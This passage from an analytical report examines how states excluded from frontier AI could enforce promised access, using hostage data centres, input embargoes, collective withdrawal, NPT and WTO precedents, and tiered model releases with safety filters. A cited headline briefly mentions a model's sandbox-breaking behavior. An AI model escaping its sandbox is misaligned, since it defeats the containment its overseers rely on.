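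The excluded state has the strongest motive of any host to enforce the forfeit. But if it keeps the seized chips, it gains the computing power that the restrictions on it were meant to deny. The parties could require it to destroy the chips, which compensates nobody, or to hand them to an operator that rents them out only for running approved models. The rent could go to the excluded state.

### What the host can actually seize

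The owner may be able to make the chips useless before the host can take them. Harack and colleagues expect that each party might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy the memory devices at a neutral site, to protect its secrets from a physical attack. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, denies that its products contain a kill switch. Even without one, a host that lacked the owner's passwords, spare parts and software updates would struggle to run a large site for long.

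An owner who disables the chips in a seized data centre still loses them, so the threat of seizure can still deter stalling. But a disabled data centre gives the host state little or no compensation, and so less reason to seize it.

A bigger problem is that a developer whose government plans to stall can reduce its loss in advance by moving its important work home and stopping shipments of new chips. Inspectors would notice this only if they were measuring what the data centre did. The agreement should therefore set a minimum amount of working capacity and treat a shortfall as a default.

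The host may also have less control over a data centre than its location suggests. Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and asked which governments could give orders to the companies running them. They conclude that a local data centre does not guarantee sovereignty if a foreign company operates it. When the operator is American, the United States can use it to regulate chips that have already left the country. To use a data centre as a hostage, the host would need its own staff at the site and control of the power supply.

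Even then, the owner's government can retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order letting it block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, because it feared the owner was moving production and know-how to China. Within days China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of the company's chips and was outside Dutch control. Carmakers in several countries ran short of chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

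### A hostage that loses value

AI chips age quickly. Suppose a $53 billion site loses 35% of its value each year (an invented rate), and the host can seize one part of it for each month of delay.

| Months since the start | Value of the site ($bn) | Needed for a promise that ends after two years ($bn) | Needed for a promise that always has two years to run ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
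| 6 | 43 | 40 | 53 |
| 12 | 35 | 27 | 53 |
| 24 | 23 | 0 | 53 |

The site's loss of value does no harm if the promise has a fixed end, because the site is always worth at least as much as the access still owed. Under an open-ended promise, the owner would have to add about $19 billion of new equipment every year to maintain that value, and it could stop doing so, as Iran stopped topping up the Security Account.

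A developer may stand to lose more than a data centre's purchase price, because when chips are scarce it can't replace a gigawatt of computing power for many months at any price. Unlike the loss of cash, this loss would be greatest when AI is advancing fastest, which is also when delay is most tempting.

Patell and Guest consider whether the owner might take the chips back by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the owner would have to strike the host and the state it was betraying at the same moment, which is harder than attacking one of them. This holds only if the host is watching closely and has explosives, or something equally quick, ready in the building.

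### The attacks on Gulf data centres

Iran showed in 2026 that a country other than the owner or the host can destroy a data centre. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) noted that it was not yet clear whether Iran had aimed at the data centres. But that spring, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened American technology companies by name, including Microsoft and Nvidia.

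The Amazon data centres that Iran struck had guards, fences and cameras, but these are meant to stop intruders, not missiles, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Fires and the water used to put them out added to the damage. In April a further disruption took the whole Bahrain region offline. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS announced on 15 September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

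These were ordinary cloud-computing sites. AI data centres are usually much bigger, which makes them easier to hit and more expensive to lose. This danger makes them weaker hostages, because an incumbent has less reason to keep its promise if the building it would save may be destroyed anyway. If there were a 20% chance that somebody else's war would destroy the site before the host could seize it, the $53 billion pledge would have to grow to about $66 billion. Emirati officials have suggested building underground or placing drone defences nearby, either of which would reduce the risk but add to the cost.

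The exposure of American data centres also did not deter the United States from going to war. This is only weak evidence against using chips as hostages, since Iran had made no agreement about them and the sites were small compared with what Washington thought was at stake. But it suggests that a government may risk its companies' foreign property when it cares enough about something else.

The attacks hurt the hosts too. Banking apps and payment services in the region failed while AWS helped its customers move their data. A host would do itself similar harm by seizing a data centre that its own banks and ministries relied on. A site that serves customers in other countries would be a better hostage, because closing it would do the host less harm.

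### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

The UAE's purchase of American chips shows that the side seeking access tends to provide the security in such a bargain. The UAE isn't fully an excluded state, because it hasn't accepted a ban on training frontier models. But it wanted access that only the United States could allow, and it gave up alternatives to get it. Its ambassador in Washington described the country as "all in on American tech".

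During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE reached a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, the UAE's main AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres on a matching scale. The two governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would cost at least $250 billion on the estimate above.

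The chips took a year to arrive. The US Commerce Department tied licences to Emirati investment in the United States, reportedly dollar for dollar, and issued the first ones under the deal that October. In November it approved the export of thousands more chips, subject to strict security conditions. The ambassador announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official as first AI chips* (2026). (Microsoft had already been bringing chips into the country under separate licences.)

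On 10 July the United States stopped requiring licences for the Emirati government and approved companies to buy advanced chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Semafor reported that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status. However, G42 was guaranteed licence-free purchases for only nine months.

Both sides had something to lose during the wait. Khaleej Times puts existing Emirati investment in the United States at $1 trillion, with another $1.4 trillion promised over ten years. The first figure may be too high, but all of the existing investment is subject to American law, and Washington could freeze it as it froze Iran's assets in 1979. On the American side, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus was to have 200 megawatts, worth about $10 billion at $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI was supposed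 to take a fifth of the campus, but by September 2026 it had not signed a lease.

So the recipient's capital was by far the larger hostage, and the United States could delay at very little risk. G42 may soon give up still more. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports indications from Emirati officials that it plans to become an American company with mostly American owners.

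The UAE also won its new status without threatening anything on its soil. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's support in the war against Iran, in which the country carried out dozens of air strikes, and its importance as a trading partner. Critics in Congress point instead to an Emirati deal in January 2025 to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Whichever explanation is right, few excluded states could offer the same.

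### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Owning part of a supplier might seem safer than investing elsewhere in its country. Iran tried this in the 1970s with Eurodif, a company set up by France and several other European countries to enrich uranium for nuclear power stations. In 1974 the Shah's government lent $1 billion towards the plant in southern France, and it later lent another $180 million. In return it was to have the right to buy 10% of the output.

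Iran also became a shareholder in 1975. According to a 1977 American document in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran owned 40% of a French-Iranian company that held 25% of Eurodif. This gave Iran an indirect 10% share, while France kept control of both companies and the plant.

After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government abandoned most of the nuclear programme, stopped paying and asked for its loan back. Later it also wanted uranium, which France refused to supply. France began repaying the loan in 1986, and the two governments settled the remaining claims in 1991. Iran recovered its money with interest and kept its shares, but Eurodif never delivered enriched uranium to it.

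Iran was partly to blame, because it had cancelled its own contracts. But its investment in the plant gave it no way to force delivery. Iran was left with a claim that took more than a decade to settle, while France kept the building, the technology and the uranium. Under Vernon's reasoning, Iran was the investor with a sunk stake and France was the host.

The case came up again when Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and join a venture to enrich uranium on Russian soil. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* called foreign enrichment "a troubled model". An excluded state that is offered shares in an American AI company, instead of models it can run itself, has the same reason for caution, because the shares might rise in value even while an embargo cut off its access to the models.

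### Rare earths, lithography and chip factories

Some countries have leverage because an incumbent needs what they sell. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks carmakers were short of magnets, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory.

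In October 2025 China announced far broader controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review of uses in advanced chips. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026, and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new export-control rule for a year. China kept the licences it had introduced in April.

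Controls on a needed material can therefore get even the United States to act quickly. But China is an incumbent, so it would be among the states that owe access under an agreement. Its rare earths would help excluded states only if it chose to use them against the United States on those states' behalf.

The other important inputs come from partners of the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. Cutting off any of these supplies would stop an incumbent from adding computing power, though it could keep using the chips it already had.

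The Netherlands would find it hard to act alone, because ASML's machines contain American parts and are subject to American export rules. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. All three would also lose sales by withholding supplies. They could credibly threaten a brief interruption over an important broken promise, but probably not a long one over late access to a model.

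Most excluded states hold none of these inputs and sell AI developers nothing that developers couldn't buy elsewhere. They would depend on one of the few suppliers to act for them, and those suppliers may well get early access themselves.

### Agreed pledges and embargoes

The agreement could specify in advance when a supplier will withhold an input. For example, the incumbent might agree that if inspectors have not certified access by 1 March, ASML will stop servicing a tenth of the machines that make its chips, and another tenth each month until they do. The incumbent would know how much it stood to lose and how to stop the losses. It would also have a weaker excuse for retaliating, because it had already agreed that the supplier was entitled to withhold service.

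China's controls had no such terms. The United States had not agreed to them and couldn't be sure that a concession would end them, since a supplier that succeeds once may make another demand. This makes an embargo a threat in Williamson's sense, even when the grievance behind it is fair.

Withholding an input gives buyers a reason to look for substitutes. In 2010 Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a Chinese fishing boat captain. Japan responded by financing Lynas, an Australian producer, and finding ways to use less. Over the following decade it reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from around 90% to around 60%. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

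The incumbents' own leverage also weakens each time they use it. American limits on chip sales have encouraged China to spend heavily on its own chips, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype of the machine that only ASML sells. The hardest inputs to replace take years to substitute, so they can still provide leverage for a while after a state first withholds them.

Buyers of an input can also prepare for a cutoff by stockpiling it. Suppose that losing the input would cost the incumbent $3 billion a month, more than the $2 billion a month it gains from delay. If the incumbent has six months' supply stored, it can delay for six months, gain $12 billion, and deliver access just before the shortage begins, so the pledge would deter only longer delays.

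Even under an agreed pledge, the incumbent could weaken the threat of a cut-off by finding a substitute, and it would know exactly which input to replace. An incumbent that means to deliver on time has less reason to spend billions on a substitute, but it may want one anyway for commercial or military reasons. The parties could have inspectors estimate each year what a cut-off would cost the incumbent, taking stockpiles and new suppliers into account. If the estimate fell below an agreed minimum, the incumbent would have to make up the difference with cash or chips.

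## Threats by excluded states to withdraw together

Most excluded states host no large data centre that they could seize, and they sell nothing that an incumbent needs. But they have all promised restraint, and if an incumbent withholds access, they could leave the agreement together or suspend some of their duties under it. The incumbent would then lose the restraint it had bargained for.

The law of treaties already lets the other parties to a multilateral treaty suspend or end it by unanimous agreement after a material breach. This does little against stalling, because a stalling incumbent denies any breach and a second incumbent could refuse its consent. An access agreement should therefore have its own trigger, such as a certificate that is 60 days overdue, and let a majority of the excluded states act on it.

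### When the threat is credible

Suppose there are twenty excluded states of equal weight. Delay is worth $2 billion a month to the incumbent, as before, and each state that leaves costs it $200 million a month in lost restraint. At least eleven states must leave before delay costs the incumbent more than it gains. The table shows what each choice is worth to one excluded state, in millions of dollars a month, if the incumbent keeps refusing access. All the figures are invented.

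| Choice | Fewer than ten others leave | Ten or more others leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | −50 |
| Leave | −100 | +50 |
| Accept a separate deal | +60 | +60 |

A state that withdraws with few others does badly, because the incumbent can cut off its chip supply and punish it in other ways. If most of the excluded states withdraw together, the incumbent has to divide its retaliation among them, and they can share computing power and researchers. A state that stays then remains under restrictions that no longer bind the others.

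Without the separate deal, each state wants to leave if enough others do and to stay if they don't, so its choice depends on what it expects them to do. With these figures, it should leave only if it thinks the chance that at least ten others will leave is above one half. An incumbent may therefore be able to prevent a joint withdrawal just by creating a little doubt about whether enough states will leave.

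The separate deal is worse for the coalition. A state offered $60 million a month does better by accepting than by leaving with the others or staying without a deal. The incumbent needs to offer this to only ten states, which costs $600 million a month. The remaining ten are too few to make delay unprofitable, so they stay, and the incumbent keeps $1.4 billion of its monthly gain. Bribery would become unprofitable only if each state held out for more than $200 million a month. Schelling's advice to bet with many people doesn't help much, because the incumbent only needs to bribe half the states.

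The agreement could require an incumbent that gives access to one excluded state to offer the same to all. In the example, this would double the cost of the deals to $1.2 billion. The incumbent would still gain overall, but every excluded state would get something. The rule would be hard to enforce because a government can bundle access with other terms. The UAE's separate deal for American chips came with promises of investment, and there is no clear way to determine what an equal offer to Kenya would be.

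A handful of governments would decide whether the threat was serious, because India or Japan could do far more outside the agreement than a country with no large data centres. A small state might still matter if it let foreign developers carry out training runs that were illegal elsewhere. The incumbents would probably respond by stopping chip sales to it, as "Chips for Peace" proposes for non-members.

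### Who goes first

The table assumes that the incumbent never gives way. If the excluded states expect it to, each has a reason to stay and let the others withdraw, since it may get access anyway. Governments that impose economic sanctions face the same difficulty. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argued that one state usually takes the lead while others are tempted to free ride, so the leader has to win them over with threats or side payments. They must also believe that the leader will follow through. A leader is more credible if it has chosen costly sanctions or acted through an international institution, because backing down would then be more embarrassing.

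Martin found that costly measures coincided with high cooperation in data on 99 sanctions cases since 1945. Martin acknowledges that the data leave out any sanctions that never happened because nobody would lead. The United States led many of these efforts, and it had plenty to offer its partners. A coalition of excluded states may have no member that can afford to compensate the rest.

The parties could reverse the default, as in a snapback, so that no state would have to be the first to withdraw. Everyone's restrictions would lapse on a set date unless the excluded states voted to renew them, so an incumbent that wanted to keep the restrictions would have to win that vote. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) once had a similar date.

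### The extension of 1995

Under the NPT, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and members could share in civilian nuclear technology. After 25 years, a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

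Non-nuclear states were a large majority of the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they could have agreed only to a limited extension and made the nuclear powers seek their agreement again for the next one. Indonesia and several others wanted renewable periods of 25 years. The United States and its allies wanted the treaty to be permanent, and more than 100 of the 178 members sponsored a Canadian proposal to make it so. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons, helped arrange a compromise. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

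In return, the nuclear powers accepted a set of principles under which they would help to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, seek an early ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and keep reducing their arsenals. The conference also strengthened the five-yearly reviews and called for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. There was no penalty for breaking these promises, and the extension took effect whether or not anyone kept them.

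Governments finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999. They have not agreed to ban the production of weapons material, and there is no Middle Eastern zone. At the 2015 review, the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the zone, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

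The nuclear powers did cut the world's stock of warheads by well over half after 1995, to 12,241 in January 2025, a count quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But most of the cuts came from the United States and Russia retiring Cold War weapons, which suited both of them. New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026.

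The 2026 NPT review conference ended on 22 May without a final document, the third failure in a row. The last agreed document dates from 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on a sentence faulting Iran, which Iran refused to accept. Iran also wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators had already dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on replacing New START.

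Jiji Press blamed the conference's failure on differences over disarmament, while Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes it as the third deadlock in a row over a single regional issue. The failure did not release any state from the treaty. Reviews work by consensus, so a dissatisfied state can block a document, but the nuclear powers can do without one. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, reports that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses six months later.

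Non-nuclear states could still leave the treaty with three months' notice, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. In 2017, 122 states instead voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

When the non-nuclear states agreed in 1995 to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, they gave up the threat of letting it lapse, but that threat may not have given them much leverage. The treaty protects them mainly from one another. A government that let it lapse to punish Washington would also have freed its own neighbours to build a bomb, which helps explain why so many non-nuclear states wanted it to be permanent. A shorter extension would probably have got them a hearing every few years, and perhaps some concessions, but a threat to end the treaty would have been hard to believe. Excluded states might be more willing to let AI restrictions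 lapse if they thought those restrictions mainly benefited the incumbents.

### What three countries won at the WTO

Excluded states could also stay in an agreement and suspend only the duties that matter to the incumbent's companies. The best precedents come from trade law. A small country that raises tariffs on a large one mostly makes its own imports more expensive. If it stops protecting the large country's patents or copyrights, its own people get cheaper goods and foreign companies bear much of the loss. The WTO has given three developing countries permission to suspend such protections.

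| Country | Dispute | Permitted retaliation | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | EU rules on banana imports | $201.6 million a year (2000) | A lower tariff, under a deal reached in 2009 |
| Antigua and Barbuda | US restrictions on online gambling | $21 million a year (2007) | No agreed compensation |
| Brazil | US cotton subsidies | About $829 million for 2010, partly in intellectual property | About $800 million by 2014 |

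None of the three suspended intellectual property rights. Ecuador accepted a European promise of reform in 2001, and in 2009 the EU agreed to cut its banana tariff in stages from €176 to €114 a tonne. Ecuador's threat may have helped, but the United States had imposed tariffs on European goods over the same dispute, and other banana exporters were also pressing the EU.

Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion a year. It got formal permission to retaliate only in 2013, when the United States warned that authorising piracy would scare off investors. The United States had also moved to withdraw its commitment to open its gambling market, and it settled with larger members, including the EU and Japan, by offering to open other service markets to them. More than a decade after the 2007 award, Antigua was still complaining at WTO meetings that the United States had neither complied nor compensated it.

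Brazil did much better. In 2010 it published a list of American goods that would face higher tariffs and began preparing measures against American patents and copyrights. Before any of this took effect, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. It stopped paying in 2013 and settled the case the next year for another $300 million. Brazil had a large market that American companies wanted to keep, and its preparations were far enough along to worry them. Benin and Chad had taken part in the case as third parties, and their farmers also suffered from the subsidies, but they got nothing from the settlement.

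(As with other trade remedies, the awards did not cover harm done before the retaliation was due.)

Developing countries have long wanted to retaliate together. In the 1960s Brazil and Uruguay proposed collective action under the WTO's predecessor when a rich country's breach hurt a poor one. In 2002, groups of African and least-developed countries proposed letting the WTO authorise all members to retaliate on behalf of a developing country. Mexico suggested letting a country sell its right to retaliate to another that could make better use of it. Members adopted none of these proposals. WTO rules change by consensus, so the countries most likely to face retaliation could block them.

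Collective retaliation would also have had to overcome free riding, since each country that joined in would have risked a quarrel over another country's banana exports. Mexico's plan deals with this by letting the country that buys the right to retaliate gain from using it. In an AI agreement, excluded states should get any right to act together written in before they accept restrictions, because the incumbents will have no reason to grant it afterwards.

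### The coalitions of 2026

BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies, seems the obvious group to organise a joint threat. At a summit in New Delhi in September 2026, its leaders called for better access to AI resources and a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", as quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). They also committed to implementing a 2025 statement on AI, in which BRICS leaders claimed for all countries "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI" and promised to seek a common position. They did not say what they would do if others withheld access.

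Excluded states have nothing to withdraw from yet, because they have not accepted any restrictions in exchange for access to AI. If they negotiated such a deal, it would help to start by claiming a right to develop AI, because any restriction would then be a concession for which they could ask for something in return.

The membership is a bigger problem. China belongs to BRICS and would be one of the incumbents facing the threat. The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement with Washington, and it fought against Iran, another member, this year. Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) reports that BRICS foreign ministers could not agree on a joint declaration in May because they disagreed about the region. The leaders agreed on one in September, but it is much easier to sign a statement that AI should benefit everyone than a promise to give up chip imports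 together.

At the summit, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa proposed that BRICS set up a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to an opinion article from ITWeb (2026). This would help because excluded states with their own evaluators would not have to rely on an incumbent's claim that a model was too dangerous to share. They would also be more likely to agree with each other on whether a delay justified leaving.

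On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The resulting Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips.

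Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the Call as a political appeal without firm funding. Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to build AI capacity, but the closing declaration names no donors. There is no evidence of commitments from the United States or China, and it is unclear which governments will formally support the Call. Like the BRICS statements, the Call gives the excluded states no duties they could suspend.

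Two leaders came closer to a threat. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that the buyer's ability to shut off an AI system should be a condition of purchase. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles to get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Excluded states could also use access to their markets to enforce delivery. They would have to restrict products that the incumbent's developers already sell, because refusing to buy a model that the incumbent is withholding would achieve nothing. The United States and the European Union buy far more of these products than Barbados does, but a bloc that included India, Brazil and Indonesia would be hard to ignore.

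### Other suppliers and open models

An excluded state that quarrels with one incumbent may turn to the other. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reports that in July 2026 China was offering developing countries training and infrastructure and seeking more influence over global AI rules. If only the United States owed access, a threat to work with China might worry Washington more than a threat to build models alone. The rivalry also gives each incumbent a reason to make early offers to the most useful states, which divides the coalition of excluded states. If both countries led the agreement, an excluded state could not get the newest models elsewhere.

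A state that withdrew could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Just before the Bridgetown summit, a UN scientific panel advised that countries can build useful AI by adapting these models or making narrower ones. It also said that the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models remain uncertain. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel also considers good local data the scarcest investment.

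Open models make states better off outside an agreement than they would otherwise be. If they raised the value of leaving together in the example from $50 million to $80 million a month, the incumbent's offer of $60 million would no longer be enough. But members that stay can often use the same models. The superintelligence treaty drafted in 2025, for instance, allows members to train existing models further, enough for most local adaptation. Open models strengthen the threat to leave only to the extent that the agreement prevents members from using or improving them.

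Open models also make access to the frontier less valuable, so a government that is content with one may not want a confrontation. And an agreement to contain dangerous AI might well stop companies from releasing the weights of stronger models.

### The danger to those who leave

The restrictions may exist because advanced AI is dangerous. If eleven states leave and resume training, or if the agreement collapses and the incumbents also race each other, the states that left are exposed to the danger too. Suppose this danger costs every excluded state an average of $80 million a month once eleven have left, whether it left or stayed. Leaving together is then worth −$30 million instead of +$50 million, compared with zero if nobody leaves.

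So the coalition would be worse off if it carried out its threat, and the incumbent can work that out. The threat still has force, though. Once a walkout started, most members would follow, because a state that stayed while the others left would now lose $130 million a month. The incumbent would face the same danger, which adds to its losses. The outcome then depends on which side fears AI more, so a government that signed mainly because it feared AI is at a disadvantage. A government that signed mainly to get models can threaten to leave more convincingly, though its safety-minded partners may not want it to.

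The excluded states can reduce the danger by suspending their duties in stages. They might begin by ending legal protection for the stalling developers' patents and copyrights, which would cost those companies money without restarting any training runs. Next they could allow themselves training runs only large enough to match models that anyone can download. That would add little risk and let them reopen laboratories and bring back researchers.

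The early stages of a withdrawal would hurt the incumbent less than a full withdrawal, because the incumbent mainly wanted the other states' restraint at the frontier. If the early stages cost it only $500 million a month, it would keep delaying to gain $2 billion. They are mainly useful as preparation for a full withdrawal, because the incumbent need not fear one that would take months to have any effect.

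## Access that meets the deadline but not the promise

Missing the delivery date forfeits a deposit or triggers a joint withdrawal. An incumbent can avoid both by delivering something on time that is worth much less than what it promised. This token compliance satisfies the wording and date of the promise while withholding its substance. A heavier penalty for lateness does not prevent token compliance and may encourage it.

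### The measured-task problem

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why contracts for home remodelling so rarely penalize delay, although delays are common and very disruptive. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. The paper's explanation is that a commercial buyer can specify and check the quality of the work, while a homeowner can't measure things like courtesy or attention to detail. A builder who loses money for each late day will hurry and do worse on the parts of the job that aren't measured.

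In their model, the builder divides his attention between quality, *t*₁, which nobody can measure, and speed, *t*₂, which produces a measurable result *x*. The homeowner pays him *αx* + *β*, where *β* is a fixed fee and *α* is the strength of the incentive to be quick. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and he finds an hour on either task equally burdensome. The job is worthless to the homeowner if the builder ignores quality.

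If *α* is zero, the builder gains nothing by favouring either task, so he is willing to divide his time as the homeowner asks. If *α* is even slightly positive, only the time he spends on speed earns him more, so he drops quality altogether. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee and has no lateness clause, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

This all-or-nothing result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. In the more general version, a reward for the measured task does less harm when the tasks compete less, and can even help when doing one makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a simpler explanation for the missing clauses, that homeowners keep changing the design.

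An access agreement can't just drop the penalty, because an incumbent, unlike the builder, profits from doing the job badly. Suppose again that withholding access is worth $2 billion a month to the incumbent, and that it has a 50% chance of forfeiting $4 billion for each month it is late. It could instead deliver a weakened model on time and preserve 70% of the incumbent's advantage.

| Choice | Advantage kept ($bn a month) | Expected forfeit ($bn a month) | Net gain ($bn a month) |
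|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver in full | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver nothing | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deliver the weakened model on time | 1.4 | 0 | +1.4 |

Raising the forfeit for lateness to $40 billion would leave the last row unchanged.

### Ways to hollow out access

| Method | What the incumbent can truthfully claim | What users find |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | A capable model arrived on the date | Competitors abroad are using its successor |
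| Low usage limits | Every ministry has an account | The day's allowance is gone by mid-morning |
| Slowed output | It is the same model | An hour's work takes three |
| Filtered functions | It is the same model with safeguards | The blocked tasks are the ones they needed |
| Heavy monitoring | Nothing is blocked | They can't send it confidential records |
| Instant revocability | The service is running | Nobody dares to depend on it |
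| Weights without computing power | They own a permanent copy | They have too few chips to run it |

Several mild restrictions can combine into a severe one. A model that runs at half speed, with a usage allowance that lasts half the working day, does a quarter of the work.

Most of these methods have legitimate uses. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends many of them as ways for the United States to share AI while keeping its technological edge and preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also suggests sharing narrow models for purposes such as healthcare, which are easier to evaluate than general ones. Developers already charge different prices for different speeds. The fast mode described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) generates output up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, so an agreement that promised only "Fable 5.2" would not specify the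 speed.

### One model at several levels

Anthropic has sold the same model at two levels of access since June 2026. When a user of the public version, Fable, asks for help with certain subjects, an older model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this affects under 5% of sessions on average. That average would be of little use to a security team, whose requests might go to the older model all day, even though a law firm might never notice the switch.

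The next pair came out on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities in source code, but an older Opus model handles requests to write exploits or to test a network's defences by attacking it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, and Mythos scored 60.9%. An inspector who looked only at general scores would think the two versions nearly equal, although Fable 5.1 does not handle some kinds of security work.

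OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in September with different levels of access. The public version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but it could not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and members of the Daybreak Blue programme were to get them later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but notes that its results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default version. An excluded state that accepted the published scores as proof of delivery could therefore receive a model that did not match them.

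### Caution or token compliance

Both developers gave safety reasons for these limits. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic tuned Fable's filters conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. Without the filters, the public might have had to wait longer, so a filtered model delivered on time can be a reasonable compromise.

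Some side effects of safeguards would look like sabotage to a suspicious customer. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that did not seem related to cybersecurity. The company monitors all outside use in which Astra operates other software, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and has trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as high risk. If an incumbent could influence who was flagged, it could give a whole country a worse model under the same name.

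The filters have become less intrusive over time. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further fall of about 60% with Fable 5.2. If the two figures are comparable, which they may not be, about a sixth of the original interventions remain. A cautious developer would be expected to relax its filters this way, but a stalling incumbent might also do so once its own companies had benefited from the head start.

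Comparing foreign users with domestic ones helps only if inspectors compare each version separately. Fable's filters applied to Americans too, so they gave American users of that version no advantage. Mythos 5.1, however, was available at launch only to a set of US organisations. In June the partner programme through which Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 had included roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the US government to expand access to foreign partners. Its customers abroad with an enterprise subscription could also use Claude Security, which scans code using Mythos 5.1. That gave them some of the defensive benefit without direct access to the model.

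An access agreement may require filters. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) makes preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities one of the three pillars of benefit-sharing. A blocked function therefore isn't always a breach, and the agreement has to list which functions may be blocked and for whom.

### Vaccines that arrived close to expiry

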